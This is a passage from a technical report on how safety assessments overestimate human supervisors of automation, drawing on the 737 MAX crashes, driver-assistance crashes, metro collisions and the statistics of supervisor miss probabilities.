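In a functional hazard assessment, analysts list the ways a function can fail and rate the effect of each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rating determines how strict the requirements for design, procedures and training are. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS up to its full authority as "major". In Boeing's scheme, this meant the failure had a remote probability and might reduce the pilots' control, reduce the system's redundancy or increase the pilots' workload. The Indonesian investigators noted that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

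Boeing's severity rating for an unwanted activation makes sense only if the pilots correct the activation, because an uncorrected one can destroy the aircraft. ISO 26262 rates the driver's contribution on a separate scale, so reviewers can see it and object. Boeing's assessment included the pilots' contribution in the severity rating. This implied that the probability of the pilots failing to correct the activation was close to zero, but gave reviewers no separate figure to question.

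Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure or exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. If the movement continued, it expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and carry out the procedure from memory, which includes switching off the electric trim with two cutout switches. According to ThePrint, the assessment allowed one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. Malaysiakini reports that Boeing assumed a response within three seconds.

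Pilots of the MAX would not have met the conditions for operator credit in a process plant. They had a suitable procedure and training for a runaway stabiliser, but no alarm for an MCAS failure and only seconds to act. The manuals and the training did not mention MCAS.

Boeing tested its assumptions in a flight simulator. Engineers made the simulated stabiliser move at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have produced, and pilots assessed the result. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the column getting heavier. In March 2016, after Boeing had decided to extend MCAS to lower speeds, pilots repeated the assessment in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same.

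Boeing's simulator test reproduced an unwanted MCAS activation but not the faulty angle-of-attack sensor that could cause it. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate how pilots responded to the activation regardless of its cause. In a real MAX, the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeeds and altitudes disagreed (IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE). Pilots in the simulator could give their full attention to a single problem, while pilots on a real flight would first have to work out which of several warnings mattered.

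A false stick shaker warning was not unusual either. Boeing's records contain 27 reports between 2001 and 2018 of the stick shaker activating on a 737 during or shortly after takeoff, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report on flight 610 by Indonesia's transport safety committee. Some of these activations may not have come from an angle-of-attack sensor, but the reports suggest that an analyst who asked what else might be happening in the cockpit could have found an answer in Boeing's files.

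Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, not just the MAX. They agreed with FAA regulations and guidance. The Indonesian committee told the victims' families that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect" (The Jakarta Post, 2019).

### What the three crews faced

The same failure had occurred on the aircraft the evening before the October 29 crash, during a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. An engineer in Denpasar had just replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. KNKT doubted that he had tested it properly, because the photographs he offered as proof were of a different aircraft.

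The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued until landing. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the aircraft repeatedly failed to climb properly. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that it was diving, and the first officer found the column too heavy to hold back. The captain then turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches. He switched it back on to see what would happen, the nose dropped again, and he switched it off for the rest of the flight. The crew flew on to Jakarta, turning the trim wheel by hand.

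This crew saved the aircraft, but they took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint's report on the Indonesian findings, 55 times the four seconds in the assessment. They also had advantages that Boeing could not have counted on. A third pilot was watching, and the captain had discussed the aircraft's recent faults with the engineer, which KNKT thinks may have helped him identify the problem.

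After landing, the captain reported the disagreeing instruments and a warning light for the control-feel system. He did not mention the stick shaker, the runaway stabiliser or the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-data lines and released the aircraft, and the maintenance log contained no warning for the next crew that it had pitched nose-down against the pilots' commands.

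On flight 610, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The captain countered each activation with his thumb switches and kept the aircraft roughly level, but neither he nor the first officer identified the failure. He asked the first officer to carry out the memory items for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took about four minutes to find the right checklist. Meanwhile, the air traffic controller gave the crew eight heading changes, having been told only that they had a flight control problem. The captain then handed over control without mentioning that he had been constantly trimming the nose up. The first officer used the switches too briefly, the force on the column rose to 103 pounds, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

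Another alert, AOA DISAGREE, could have pointed the pilots to the sensor. It was part of the MAX's certified design and was supposed to appear when the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing discovered the error after the MAX had entered service, concluded that it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for the next software update.

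The Ethiopian crew had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive in which it described the effects of a false sensor reading and told pilots to move the cutout switches to the cutout position and leave them there. On flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain countered the first activation only partly and the second fully. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them.

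That stopped MCAS, but the stabiliser was still nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. Barshi and colleagues write that the stabiliser could reach a position from which pilots could no longer stop a dive with the column or the manual trim wheel. The recorder shows two short electric trim inputs about half a minute before the impact, so someone had evidently turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated five seconds later and the aircraft dived.

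### Whether a better crew would have coped

Some engineers blame the crashes more on how the pilots flew than on Boeing's assumptions. *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* (Appicharla, 2023) cites Daniels (2020) as suggesting that good airmanship could have saved the Ethiopian aircraft. KNKT's findings lend some support to a similar view of flight 610. The first officer's training records noted trouble handling the aircraft and identifying the right checklist, which Lion Air's extra briefings had not fixed. The captain kept the aircraft under control while he was flying it. The previous evening's crew landed safely with the same false reading and the same lack of information about MCAS.

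All this makes it likely that some crews would have survived. But Boeing assumed in its assessment that an ordinary crew would respond at once, and it explicitly ruled out relying on exceptional skill. Only one of the three crews landed, and it needed nearly four minutes to deal with the problem. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from those Boeing had assumed.

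More training might have narrowed the gap if Boeing had told airlines what to train for. Training probably has limits too, because the crew of the Ethiopian flight had written instructions, chose the right switches and still lost control. They broke the instructions by restoring the electric trim, but they did so while struggling to raise the nose, and an assessment has to allow for people departing from a procedure that doesn't seem to be working.

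The official inquiries largely avoided the over-attribution error. KNKT criticised both pilots of flight 610, but its report also covers the design, the FAA's certification and the airline's mechanics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The NTSB wrote only about the assessment. In a press release, the NTSB (2019) stressed that it had left the analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, so its report does not establish how much those actions contributed.

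Appicharla objects to Daniels's explanation, arguing that pilots inherit the failures of the organisations above them. He analyses a congressional report on the MAX with much the same tools he later used for Uber. The hidden failures he lists include that Boeing presented MCAS as a mere extension of an existing system, did not treat single-point failures as critical to safety, and had no safety committee on its board until April 2019. These facts are well documented, and they explain better than the pilots' errors do why one bad sensor could cause a dive.

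His appeal to psychological biases is less convincing. It has the same weakness as in his Uber analysis, and a simpler explanation is that Boeing's engineers made the assumption because the FAA's guidance permitted it. He also calls it a contributory factor that a 2009 expert report on an earlier 737 crash, near Amsterdam, remained unpublished. He argues that Boeing might have learned from the report to distrust designs that depend on a single sensor, but nobody can know whether it would have.

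In its risk assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing rated the hazard too low mainly because it expected too much of the pilots. It expected too much of them partly because it had left out the hazard of a faulty sensor and all the alerts that came with it. Because the two errors were linked, a calculation that multiplies them as independent errors is too simple for this case. An analyst who had corrected one error would probably have noticed the other.

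### The NTSB's seven recommendations

The NTSB addressed all seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to make Boeing review every MAX assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, consider all the alerts that could accompany the failure, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It also asked the FAA to require the same of the manufacturers of all other large US-certified airliners and to inform regulators abroad. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then include these methods in its regulations and guidance. Finally, it asked the FAA to set design standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action is most urgent, and then require airliners to have these systems.

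The problem was already known in 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design, and called for better ways of including human responses in safety assessments. The NTSB also saw a parallel in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, an Airbus, in the Atlantic. French investigators concluded that the succession of failure messages had not helped that crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes.

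Sumwalt (2019), in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, his Senate testimony as chairman of the NTSB, explained that correcting MCAS would not be enough because the FAA was still using the same process to certify other aircraft. KNKT repeated the seven recommendations in its final report and added 25 of its own. Lopes Rose (2024), in the MIT thesis *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards*, also blames the standards, citing weaknesses that include poor integration of human factors and a lack of guidance on identifying assumptions.

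### Driver assistance

A driver-assistance system depends on its supervisor more openly than MCAS did, because the manufacturer tells owners that they must watch the road and that the system may fail. Even so, the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a summary of its work on automated vehicles, reports the same findings in crash after crash. The systems are considerably limited in detecting hazards, drivers can stop paying attention for long periods, and the usual check on attention, detecting the driver's hands on the steering wheel, is inadequate.

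| Crash | What the automation did | What the driver was doing | Probable cause according to the NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (Tesla) | Did not identify a truck crossing the road | Had touched the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of automated driving | Truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention |
| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (Tesla) | Steered out of the lane towards a barrier | Probably playing a game on a phone | The car's steering and the driver's lack of response |
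| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 (Ford) | Did not brake for a stationary car | Looking mostly at the navigation screen | Driver's failure to respond |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 (Ford) | Did not brake for two stationary cars | Impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone | Driver's failure to respond |

Tesla's Autopilot, the system in the first two crashes, was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path. The Williston driver was supposed to do that, and he could have seen the truck in time to brake. After that crash the NTSB recommended that carmakers monitor drivers more effectively and limit such systems to the roads they were designed for. In March 2019 another Tesla on Autopilot drove under a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver.

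The Mountain View case suggests that a warning isn't enough to make someone a good supervisor. The driver had told his family that Autopilot had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, but he still wasn't watching when the car reached it.

Ford allowed drivers using its BlueCruise system to take their hands off the wheel on approved highways at up to 80 mph. Yet according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph. At long range, the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. Uber had suppressed its car's braking in Tempe for a similar reason.

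Automatic emergency braking was a separate system and could in principle react at those speeds. But Ford told investigators that it would not have expected current systems to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at night and at high speed, as in the two crashes. Between 65 and 80 mph, the driver was therefore the only dependable safeguard against a car stopped in the lane. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the system's limitations, including poor detection of unlit vehicles at night, but did not mention the 65 mph threshold.

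Ford used a camera that tracked drivers' eyes to check that they were watching the road. The system gave a warning after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, during which a car at 75 mph travels 550 feet. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count, so a driver could look at the road about 4% of the time and never get a warning.

The San Antonio driver came close to this limit. In the five seconds before he hit a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, killing its driver, he looked forward three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The rest of the time he looked mainly at the central screen, where he had been following directions to a charging station. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

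Ford chose the 65 mph threshold itself, so it cannot have underestimated the hazard out of ignorance. It did overestimate the supervisor, or at least it built a monitor that would overestimate how well the driver was supervising. It is unclear whether Ford's engineers had estimated how often such a driver would miss a stopped car, and without that figure one can't say by how much they were wrong.

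The stopped Honda would have been hard for an attentive driver to avoid too. Moments earlier, the car ahead of the Ford had swerved out of the lane to get around it. In Philadelphia, the driver ahead of the Ford also swerved around the stopped cars, but lost control and hit the roadside barriers. Both were ordinary drivers with their hands on the wheel.

The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence about supervision, because the driver was impaired by alcohol and was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. She might well have crashed in a car with no automation. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on the investigation. The automation did make things worse in one respect, because Ford's speed-limiting function was optional in BlueCruise and drivers who used it could still set it as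 much as 20 mph above the limit. The NTSB named this poor integration as a contributing factor.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on the automation. It listed the Ford's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane as contributing factors. It did not include the monitoring system, although it found in the same report that the system did not effectively reduce distraction. In the Mountain View case, the NTSB had put the car's steering first and listed ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor. The two statements differ partly because the Tesla steered towards the barrier, while the Ford failed to stop. But the NTSB still gave the driver's lapse in San Antonio more weight than its findings justify, as it had done to a greater degree with Tempe.

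### Automatic trains

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train under automatic control ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. The control system located trains using electrical circuits in the track. A faulty circuit failed to detect the stationary train, so the system commanded the following train to continue at speed. Its operator applied the emergency brakes when she saw the train ahead, but too late to prevent the collision.

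The NTSB attributed the collision to the failed circuit and to Metro's failure to routinely use a test that would have found the fault. Metro had developed the test after a 2005 incident near Rosslyn station, when the system had also failed to detect a train and operators had prevented a collision by braking by hand. Metro therefore underestimated a hazard it had already been clearly warned about. The operator at Fort Totten did what a supervisor could do, and there is little sign that Metro overestimated its operators, because the design relied on the track circuits to keep trains apart.

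Singapore had a less serious collision at Joo Koon station on November 15, 2017, during the change from an old signalling system to a new one. When a train passed a faulty trackside circuit, the software removed a protection that should have kept other trains at a distance. The train behind stopped a short distance away, then moved forward and hit the first train, injuring more than two dozen people. The Land Transport Authority traced the collision to the signalling. The risk assessment had again clearly omitted a hazard, in this case an interaction between old and new equipment, but nothing shows that it overestimated the driver.

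These two collisions support one half of Appicharla's hypothesis about automated railways, that the industry underestimates the hazard of a collision. If anything, they contradict the other half, because investigators did not mainly blame the person in the cab in either case. It may simply be harder to blame a driver when the signalling failed than when there was a phone on the centre console.

### What case reports cannot show

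Every case so far appears in this report because something went wrong. Investigators do not open an inquiry when a pilot trims away a false MCAS command or a driver brakes for a stopped car that the software has missed. Two successes were documented, the Lion Air flight of October 28 and the braking at Rosslyn. The Lion Air flight became well known only because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. Until then, the official record of that rescue was a maintenance entry that left out the most important parts.

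The probability that pilots miss a failure cannot be calculated without counting the crews who handled it successfully. Two of the three crews in the MAX cases lost their aircraft, but this does not show that pilots miss two in three such failures, because other crews may have dealt with the same failure and reported it as poorly as the captain from Denpasar did.

A rough calculation still indicates what would have to be true for Boeing to have been right. If the true miss probability had been 1%, two crashes would correspond to about 200 false activations, about 197 of which would have had to remain unknown. That is hard to believe of a failure that shakes the control column from takeoff to landing, especially in the months after the first crash, when airlines around the world knew what to look for. With a miss probability of 20%, two crashes would correspond to about ten activations and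 seven unknown rescues. This is easier to believe, but so few crashes are compatible with a wide range of miss probabilities.

Nobody counts how often the millions of people who use driver assistance catch an error in time. Investigators also choose which crashes to examine, and they are more likely to choose those involving new technology. Regulators' data on whole fleets partly avoid this bias.

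How investigators assign causes also limits what one can learn from many cases at once. Promoters of automated driving often say that human error causes 94% of crashes. The figure comes from a 2015 statistical brief by Santokh Singh for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, based on a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. For each crash, researchers recorded one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, which is often the last failure in the chain. They assigned it to a driver in an estimated 94% of crashes, and to vehicles and the environment in about 2% each.

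The brief warns against interpreting the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault to the driver, the vehicle or the environment. A crash in which the driver brakes too late on a badly designed bend counts towards the 94%, even if a better bend would have prevented it. The survey also does not include occasions when drivers made up for a bad road or a worn tyre and arrived safely.

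Applied to supervised automation, the same rule would be misleading. A supervisor's job is to act after everything else has failed, so the last failure before a crash will nearly always be the supervisor's. Coders who followed the rule would probably have attributed the Tempe, Williston and San Antonio crashes to the driver, however often the software failed.

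## Calculating the risk of a supervised system

Whatever the true miss probability is, simple arithmetic shows how much a wrong estimate of it would matter. For a supervised automated car, the formula for the frequency of harm becomes

accident rate = rate of dangerous automation errors × miss probability.

Each dangerous error is a demand on the supervisor. The formula leaves out some accidents, such as those that supervisors cause by intervening when the automation is working well. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

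Suppose a company assumes that its test cars make one dangerous error every 10,000 miles and that its test drivers miss one error in 1,000. It will expect one crash every 10 million miles. If the cars really make an error every 2,500 miles and the drivers miss one in 20, there will be a crash every 50,000 miles. The company has underestimated the error rate by a factor of 4 and the miss probability by a factor of 50, so it has underestimated the risk by a factor of 200.

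| | Miles per dangerous error | Miss probability | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's assumptions | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| With the true error rate only | 2,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,500,000 |
| With the true miss probability only | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 200,000 |
| With both true values | 2,500 | 1 in 20 | 50,000 |

The two errors can only compound like this while the crash rate is unknown. Once a fleet has driven far enough under supervision, the company can count its crashes. If it still overestimates how well its drivers catch errors, it will have to conclude that its software makes more errors than it does. But the company must decide whether to put a new system on the road before it has such a record.

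### Why better automation may not reduce crashes

The company could try to reduce crashes by improving the software. Suppose the improvements make dangerous errors ten times rarer, or one every 25,000 miles. A test driver may now go for months without having to prevent a crash. If the drivers watch less closely as a result and miss one error in two instead of one in 20, the cars will still crash once every 50,000 miles.

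In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic reasons to expect something like this. She was writing mainly about process plants, where operators monitored automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, she argued that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person can no longer pay proper attention to a display that hardly ever changes. She also argued that operators will not monitor automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

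An operator who does notice a problem may no longer be able to deal with it. Manual skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator may overcorrect like a beginner. They will also be slower to recall how the plant works, because they seldom use that knowledge. And they may not know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, while an operator who must take over from automation at once has to act on minimal information. The operator also has to take over when the process is probably behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.

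Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She gives a persuasive reason why the miss probability should rise, but she did not measure how fast it rises. The tenfold increase in the example is an assumption, and later experiments have measured misses directly. Driving also gives a supervisor more to look at than a steady instrument panel, though very little of it may require action.

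The miss probability may also rise because developers can most easily fix the errors that supervisors catch and report, so the errors that remain may be harder to catch. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) raises the similar possibility that training a neural network might make a separate error checker less effective at catching the network's mistakes. A test driver who has learned to expect the software's old mistakes could also be less effective at catching its new ones.

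A large enough improvement in automation must reduce the crash rate, because the probability that a driver misses an error cannot exceed 1. If drivers start by missing one error in 20, their miss rate can rise at most 20-fold, so making the software's dangerous errors more than 20 times rarer always reduces the crash rate. A car that makes a dangerous error every 2.5 million miles will crash no more often than that even if its driver is asleep. The problem is automation that is good enough to make people stop watching but still makes dangerous errors fairly often.

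Bainbridge also described conditions under which a supervisor can remain effective. The most important is an alarm, because the operator then doesn't have to discover the failure by watching. Slow failures also help, because they give the operator several minutes to work out what is happening. A process that can shut itself down cheaply and safely should do so automatically. Operators can keep up their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short part of every shift, or by practising on a realistic simulator. Operators who handle alarms throughout the day get this practice from their ordinary work. Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds, and that nobody should build the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

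A motorist whose car fails to recognise a stopped vehicle at 70 mph, and gives no warning, has almost none of these advantages. A process operator with a working alarm and 20 minutes to respond has the two that matter most, so Bainbridge's argument does not invalidate every assessment that counts human intervention as reducing risk.

### Moral hazard

In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner offer a different explanation of why people relax around reliable automation. Moral hazard, a term economists usually apply to insurance, is the tendency to take more risks when somebody else will bear the consequences. The engineers apply it to two situations. In the first, the owner of an autonomous system passes risk to a buyer or operator, for example by not disclosing a known defect. In the second, people pass risk to the system itself. A pedestrian who has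 learned that driverless cars always stop may step out in front of them, which gives the cars more difficult situations to handle. The rate of dangerous errors could then rise even though the software had not got worse.

They interpret the Tempe crash in the second way. On their account, the test driver had seen the car drive correctly for so long that she felt insured against loss and left the safety of the trip to the software. In their view, she did not care more about a television show than about human life. They call their paper speculative, and they have no direct evidence of what she believed.

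Their explanation leads to a different prediction from Bainbridge's. If supervisors stop watching because they feel insured, closer monitoring and penalties should restore their attention, much as a deductible makes an insured motorist more careful. Penalties will help much less if supervisors stop because nobody can watch an uneventful scene for hours. Uber threatened to dismiss drivers who used their phones, but it checked them so rarely that its experience fits both explanations.

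Companies may face a moral hazard when they assess a human supervisor. A company that counts on the driver to catch errors can avoid paying for another safeguard, while people on the road take on most of the extra risk and the driver may get the blame.

### When errors and misses occur together

An analyst who multiplies an average error rate by an average miss probability assumes that the two are unrelated. They may well be related, because darkness or heavy rain can cause software errors and make a hazard harder for the driver to see. In this example, a fleet does 80% of its driving by day and 20% by night.

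| | Dangerous errors per 10,000 miles | Miss probability | Crashes per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.5 | 2% | 0.01 |
| Night | 3 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Average over all miles | 1 | 5.6% | 0.128 |

Multiplying the averages gives 1 × 0.056 = 0.056 crashes per 10,000 miles. The true figure is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.128, which is 2.3 times as high. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 0.072, which is larger than the analyst's estimate.

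Both of the analyst's averages are correct, but the miss probability should be averaged over demands rather than miles. The fleet drives a fifth of its miles at night, but 60% of the dangerous errors happen then, so the drivers miss 12.8% of all errors. A company that checked its drivers' attention by sampling video at random moments would get 5.6%. It would need to sample more heavily from the conditions in which its software fails. It could also stop driving at night, which would reduce the crash rate from 0.128 to 0.01 per 10,000 miles.

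Dependence can also make the true risk lower than the estimate. If night driving made drivers so nervous that they missed only 2% of errors at night, compared with 20% by day, multiplying the averages would give 0.164 crashes per 10,000 miles, while the true figure would be 0.092. Analysts therefore need to find out whether dependence raises or lowers the risk, and until they know, they should probably assume that it raises it. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) recommends a similar default for successive errors in a car's distance estimates: without strong arguments against positive dependence, developers should show that the system is safe even if the errors tend to occur together.

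The dependence was more direct in the 737 MAX, because the faulty sensor that triggered MCAS also set off the warnings that made MCAS harder to identify. An analyst who studies the software and the pilots separately will easily overlook such a connection. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, report that many existing methods do not model hardware, humans and software together.

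### How many demands it takes to show a low miss probability

A company that claims a miss probability of 1 in 1,000 could try to prove it by counting the supervisor's misses. If a supervisor misses each demand with probability *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no misses are observed, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, the bound is approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

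Thirty demands without a miss therefore support the failure rate of 1 in 10 that process plants usually assume for an operator, and 300 support the 1 in 100 of the "simply controllable" class in ISO 26262. Supporting a rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 3,000 demands without a miss. If the cars make a dangerous error every 10,000 miles, collecting that many demands requires 30 million miles of driving.

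Any miss during testing increases the number of demands needed. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, does the same calculation for fatal crashes in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (2019). Americans drove about 85 million miles per death in 2016. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well, a developer would need 255 million miles without a death, 403 million with one or 535 million with two. By the same ratios, the claim of 1 in 1,000 would require about 4,700 demands with one miss and 6,300 with two.

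Disproving a bad assumption is much quicker. If drivers really miss one error in 20, there is a 95% chance that they will miss at least one of the first 59. With an error every 2,500 miles, the company would probably find out within 150,000 miles. But every miss on a public road is an accident, so to learn this safely, the company has to stage the errors off public roads.

Counting real demands is also difficult. California requires developers to report disengagements, which include cases where a test driver must take immediate control for safety. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) treats disengagements as potential accidents if no driver had been ready. Some would not have become accidents, because a sensible driver takes over before being sure the car will fail. If only one takeover in ten prevents a crash, 3,000 successful takeovers include 300 real demands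 and support a miss probability of 1 in 100.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the miss probability is constant and that demands are independent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, make the corresponding assumptions about miles driven by an automated car, and consider them an acceptable approximation in many practical situations. These assumptions are harder to defend when applied to people. Suppose that 5% of a company's drivers are so inattentive that they miss half of all errors, and the rest never miss any. If all drivers face equally many demands, the average miss probability is 1 in 40. Yet a random group of ten drivers has a 60% chance of including none of the inattentive ones, and such a group could handle 3,000 demands without a miss. The company would therefore do better to spread its tests over many drivers, even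 if each is tested only a few times.

Inferring safety from accident-free operation also requires both the system and the way people use it to stay the same, as Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. A software update that makes errors rarer may also make drivers less attentive, in which case how they handled errors before the update is little evidence of how they will perform after it. For a related reason, Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on extrapolating falling disengagement rates. Fewer takeovers may mean fewer errors, but the number of takeovers does not measure the chance that a driver will miss the next error.

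Evidence from other sources can reduce the number of demands needed. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only the prior beliefs they can justify, and the method finds the least favourable probability distribution consistent with those beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure in advance that a supervisor's miss probability is at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above 1 in 1,000. About 830 demands without a miss would then make the assessor 95% sure that the miss probability is no higher than 1 in 1,000. An assessor who was only 50% sure in advance would need about 3,300.

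The saving therefore depends on a good reason for the initial confidence. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from verifying a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Nobody can verify a driver this way, and Bainbridge's argument is a reason to start with rather low confidence in a person who has little to do.

### A safety argument for test drivers

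Instead of assuming that a test driver makes testing safe, developers can set out the claims that would have to be true. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose doing this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has three main claims:

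1. The supervisor is alert and can respond to a failure in time.
2. The supervisor manages the failure adequately.
3. The automation fails in ways that are compatible with effective human supervision.

The first two claims divide the miss probability into parts that a company can study separately. If drivers respond too late to 3% of errors and wrongly to 2% of the rest, they handle about 95% of errors correctly (0.97 × 0.98), so the miss probability is about 1 in 20. A company that measured only reaction times would find about 61% of the misses.

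The third claim is the most useful addition because it requires the developer to consider the software and the driver together. An error every few minutes keeps a driver alert but may wear them out, while an error every few months leaves them unprepared. Koopman and Osyk warn that supervision becomes harder as the automation matures, so a company that relaxes supervision because its software has improved may be doing the opposite of what is needed. The company would also have to revisit the safety case whenever the pattern of failures changed.

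Uber could hardly have supported these claims in Tempe. It trained its drivers to respond, which was some evidence for the second claim, but it seldom checked whether they were alert. Action suppression, which gave the driver no warning, contradicted the third. Writing down the argument would have given somebody a reason to ask for the missing data.

### Hidden assumptions about drivers

Some of the risk reduction credited to human drivers is hard to find because it is built into the design of an ordinary car. *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation* (Kane, Black and Koopman, 2019) collects common mistakes in the safety arguments of automated vehicles. An extract, *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), describes a risk that arises when a developer adds automation to a vehicle that another company designed for a human driver. Under ISO 26262, the original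 manufacturer may have accepted less rigorous engineering of some parts because a competent driver could cope if they failed.

When a car drives itself, someone still has to handle its failures, for example by pressing hard on the brake pedal after the power assistance fails, controlling the car after a tyre bursts, or finding a way to stop by starlight after the headlights go out. If the developer cannot see the manufacturer's analysis, it may not know which abilities the automation needs. The extract recommends reanalysing the vehicle's possible failures and treating defects reported on similar production cars as credible hazards.

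Keeping a test driver on board solves only part of this problem. The manufacturer assumed that a person would already be driving and would feel the brakes weaken or the steering pull. A supervisor may notice the fault later than a driver would, especially if the automation has been compensating for it.

Human drivers also affect the data that developers use to find hazards. Records from human-driven cars leave out situations that people habitually avoid, a problem that Koopman calls the human filter pitfall in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*. He imagines an automatic emergency braking system that works badly in tight curves. If drivers always slow down for such curves, the weakness may never show up in crash data. An automated car that takes the curves faster could then crash because of this weakness, even after the system has had years of apparently good service. Historical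 crash data have a similar gap because they show which situations people find difficult, while software may fail in situations that people handle without thinking.

The same filtering affects the record of a supervised fleet. In a 2024 press quotation reproduced by ExpertFile, a directory of experts, Koopman objected that the safety record Elon Musk cites for Tesla's automation depends on a human driver supervising it. The more errors the drivers catch, the worse the automation must be to produce a given crash record. Suppose a supervised fleet crashes once every 5 million miles because of automation errors. If its drivers catch 95% of those errors, the cars would crash once every 250,000 miles without them. If the drivers catch 99%, the cars would crash once every 50,000 miles without them.

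## Experiments on how people judge risk under uncertainty

An analyst with no data on how often a supervisor misses a failure has to rely on judgement, and psychologists have studied such judgements since the early 1970s. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, argued that people estimate probabilities with a few simple rules, which they called heuristics. These rules usually work well but can lead to severe errors. People similarly judge distance by how sharp things look, because nearby things tend to look sharper, so a hill seems closer than it is on a very clear day. An error like this, which runs in a predictable direction, is called a bias.

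Researchers have described many biases, but most have no obvious connection to supervised automation. The table lists those that would produce one of the errors discussed here, and one that would have the opposite effect.

| Finding | Error it would produce | Professionals tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little allowance for omitted causes | Underestimated hazard | Car mechanics | Yes |
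| Misjudged combinations of chances | Underestimated hazard, overestimated supervisor | Not in the main study | Similar results elsewhere |
| Anchoring on a starting figure | Depends on the figure | Estate agents | Yes |
| Overconfident ranges | Underestimated hazard, overestimated supervisor | Geotechnical engineers | Yes |
| Optimism | Overestimated supervisor | Only through project records | Yes |
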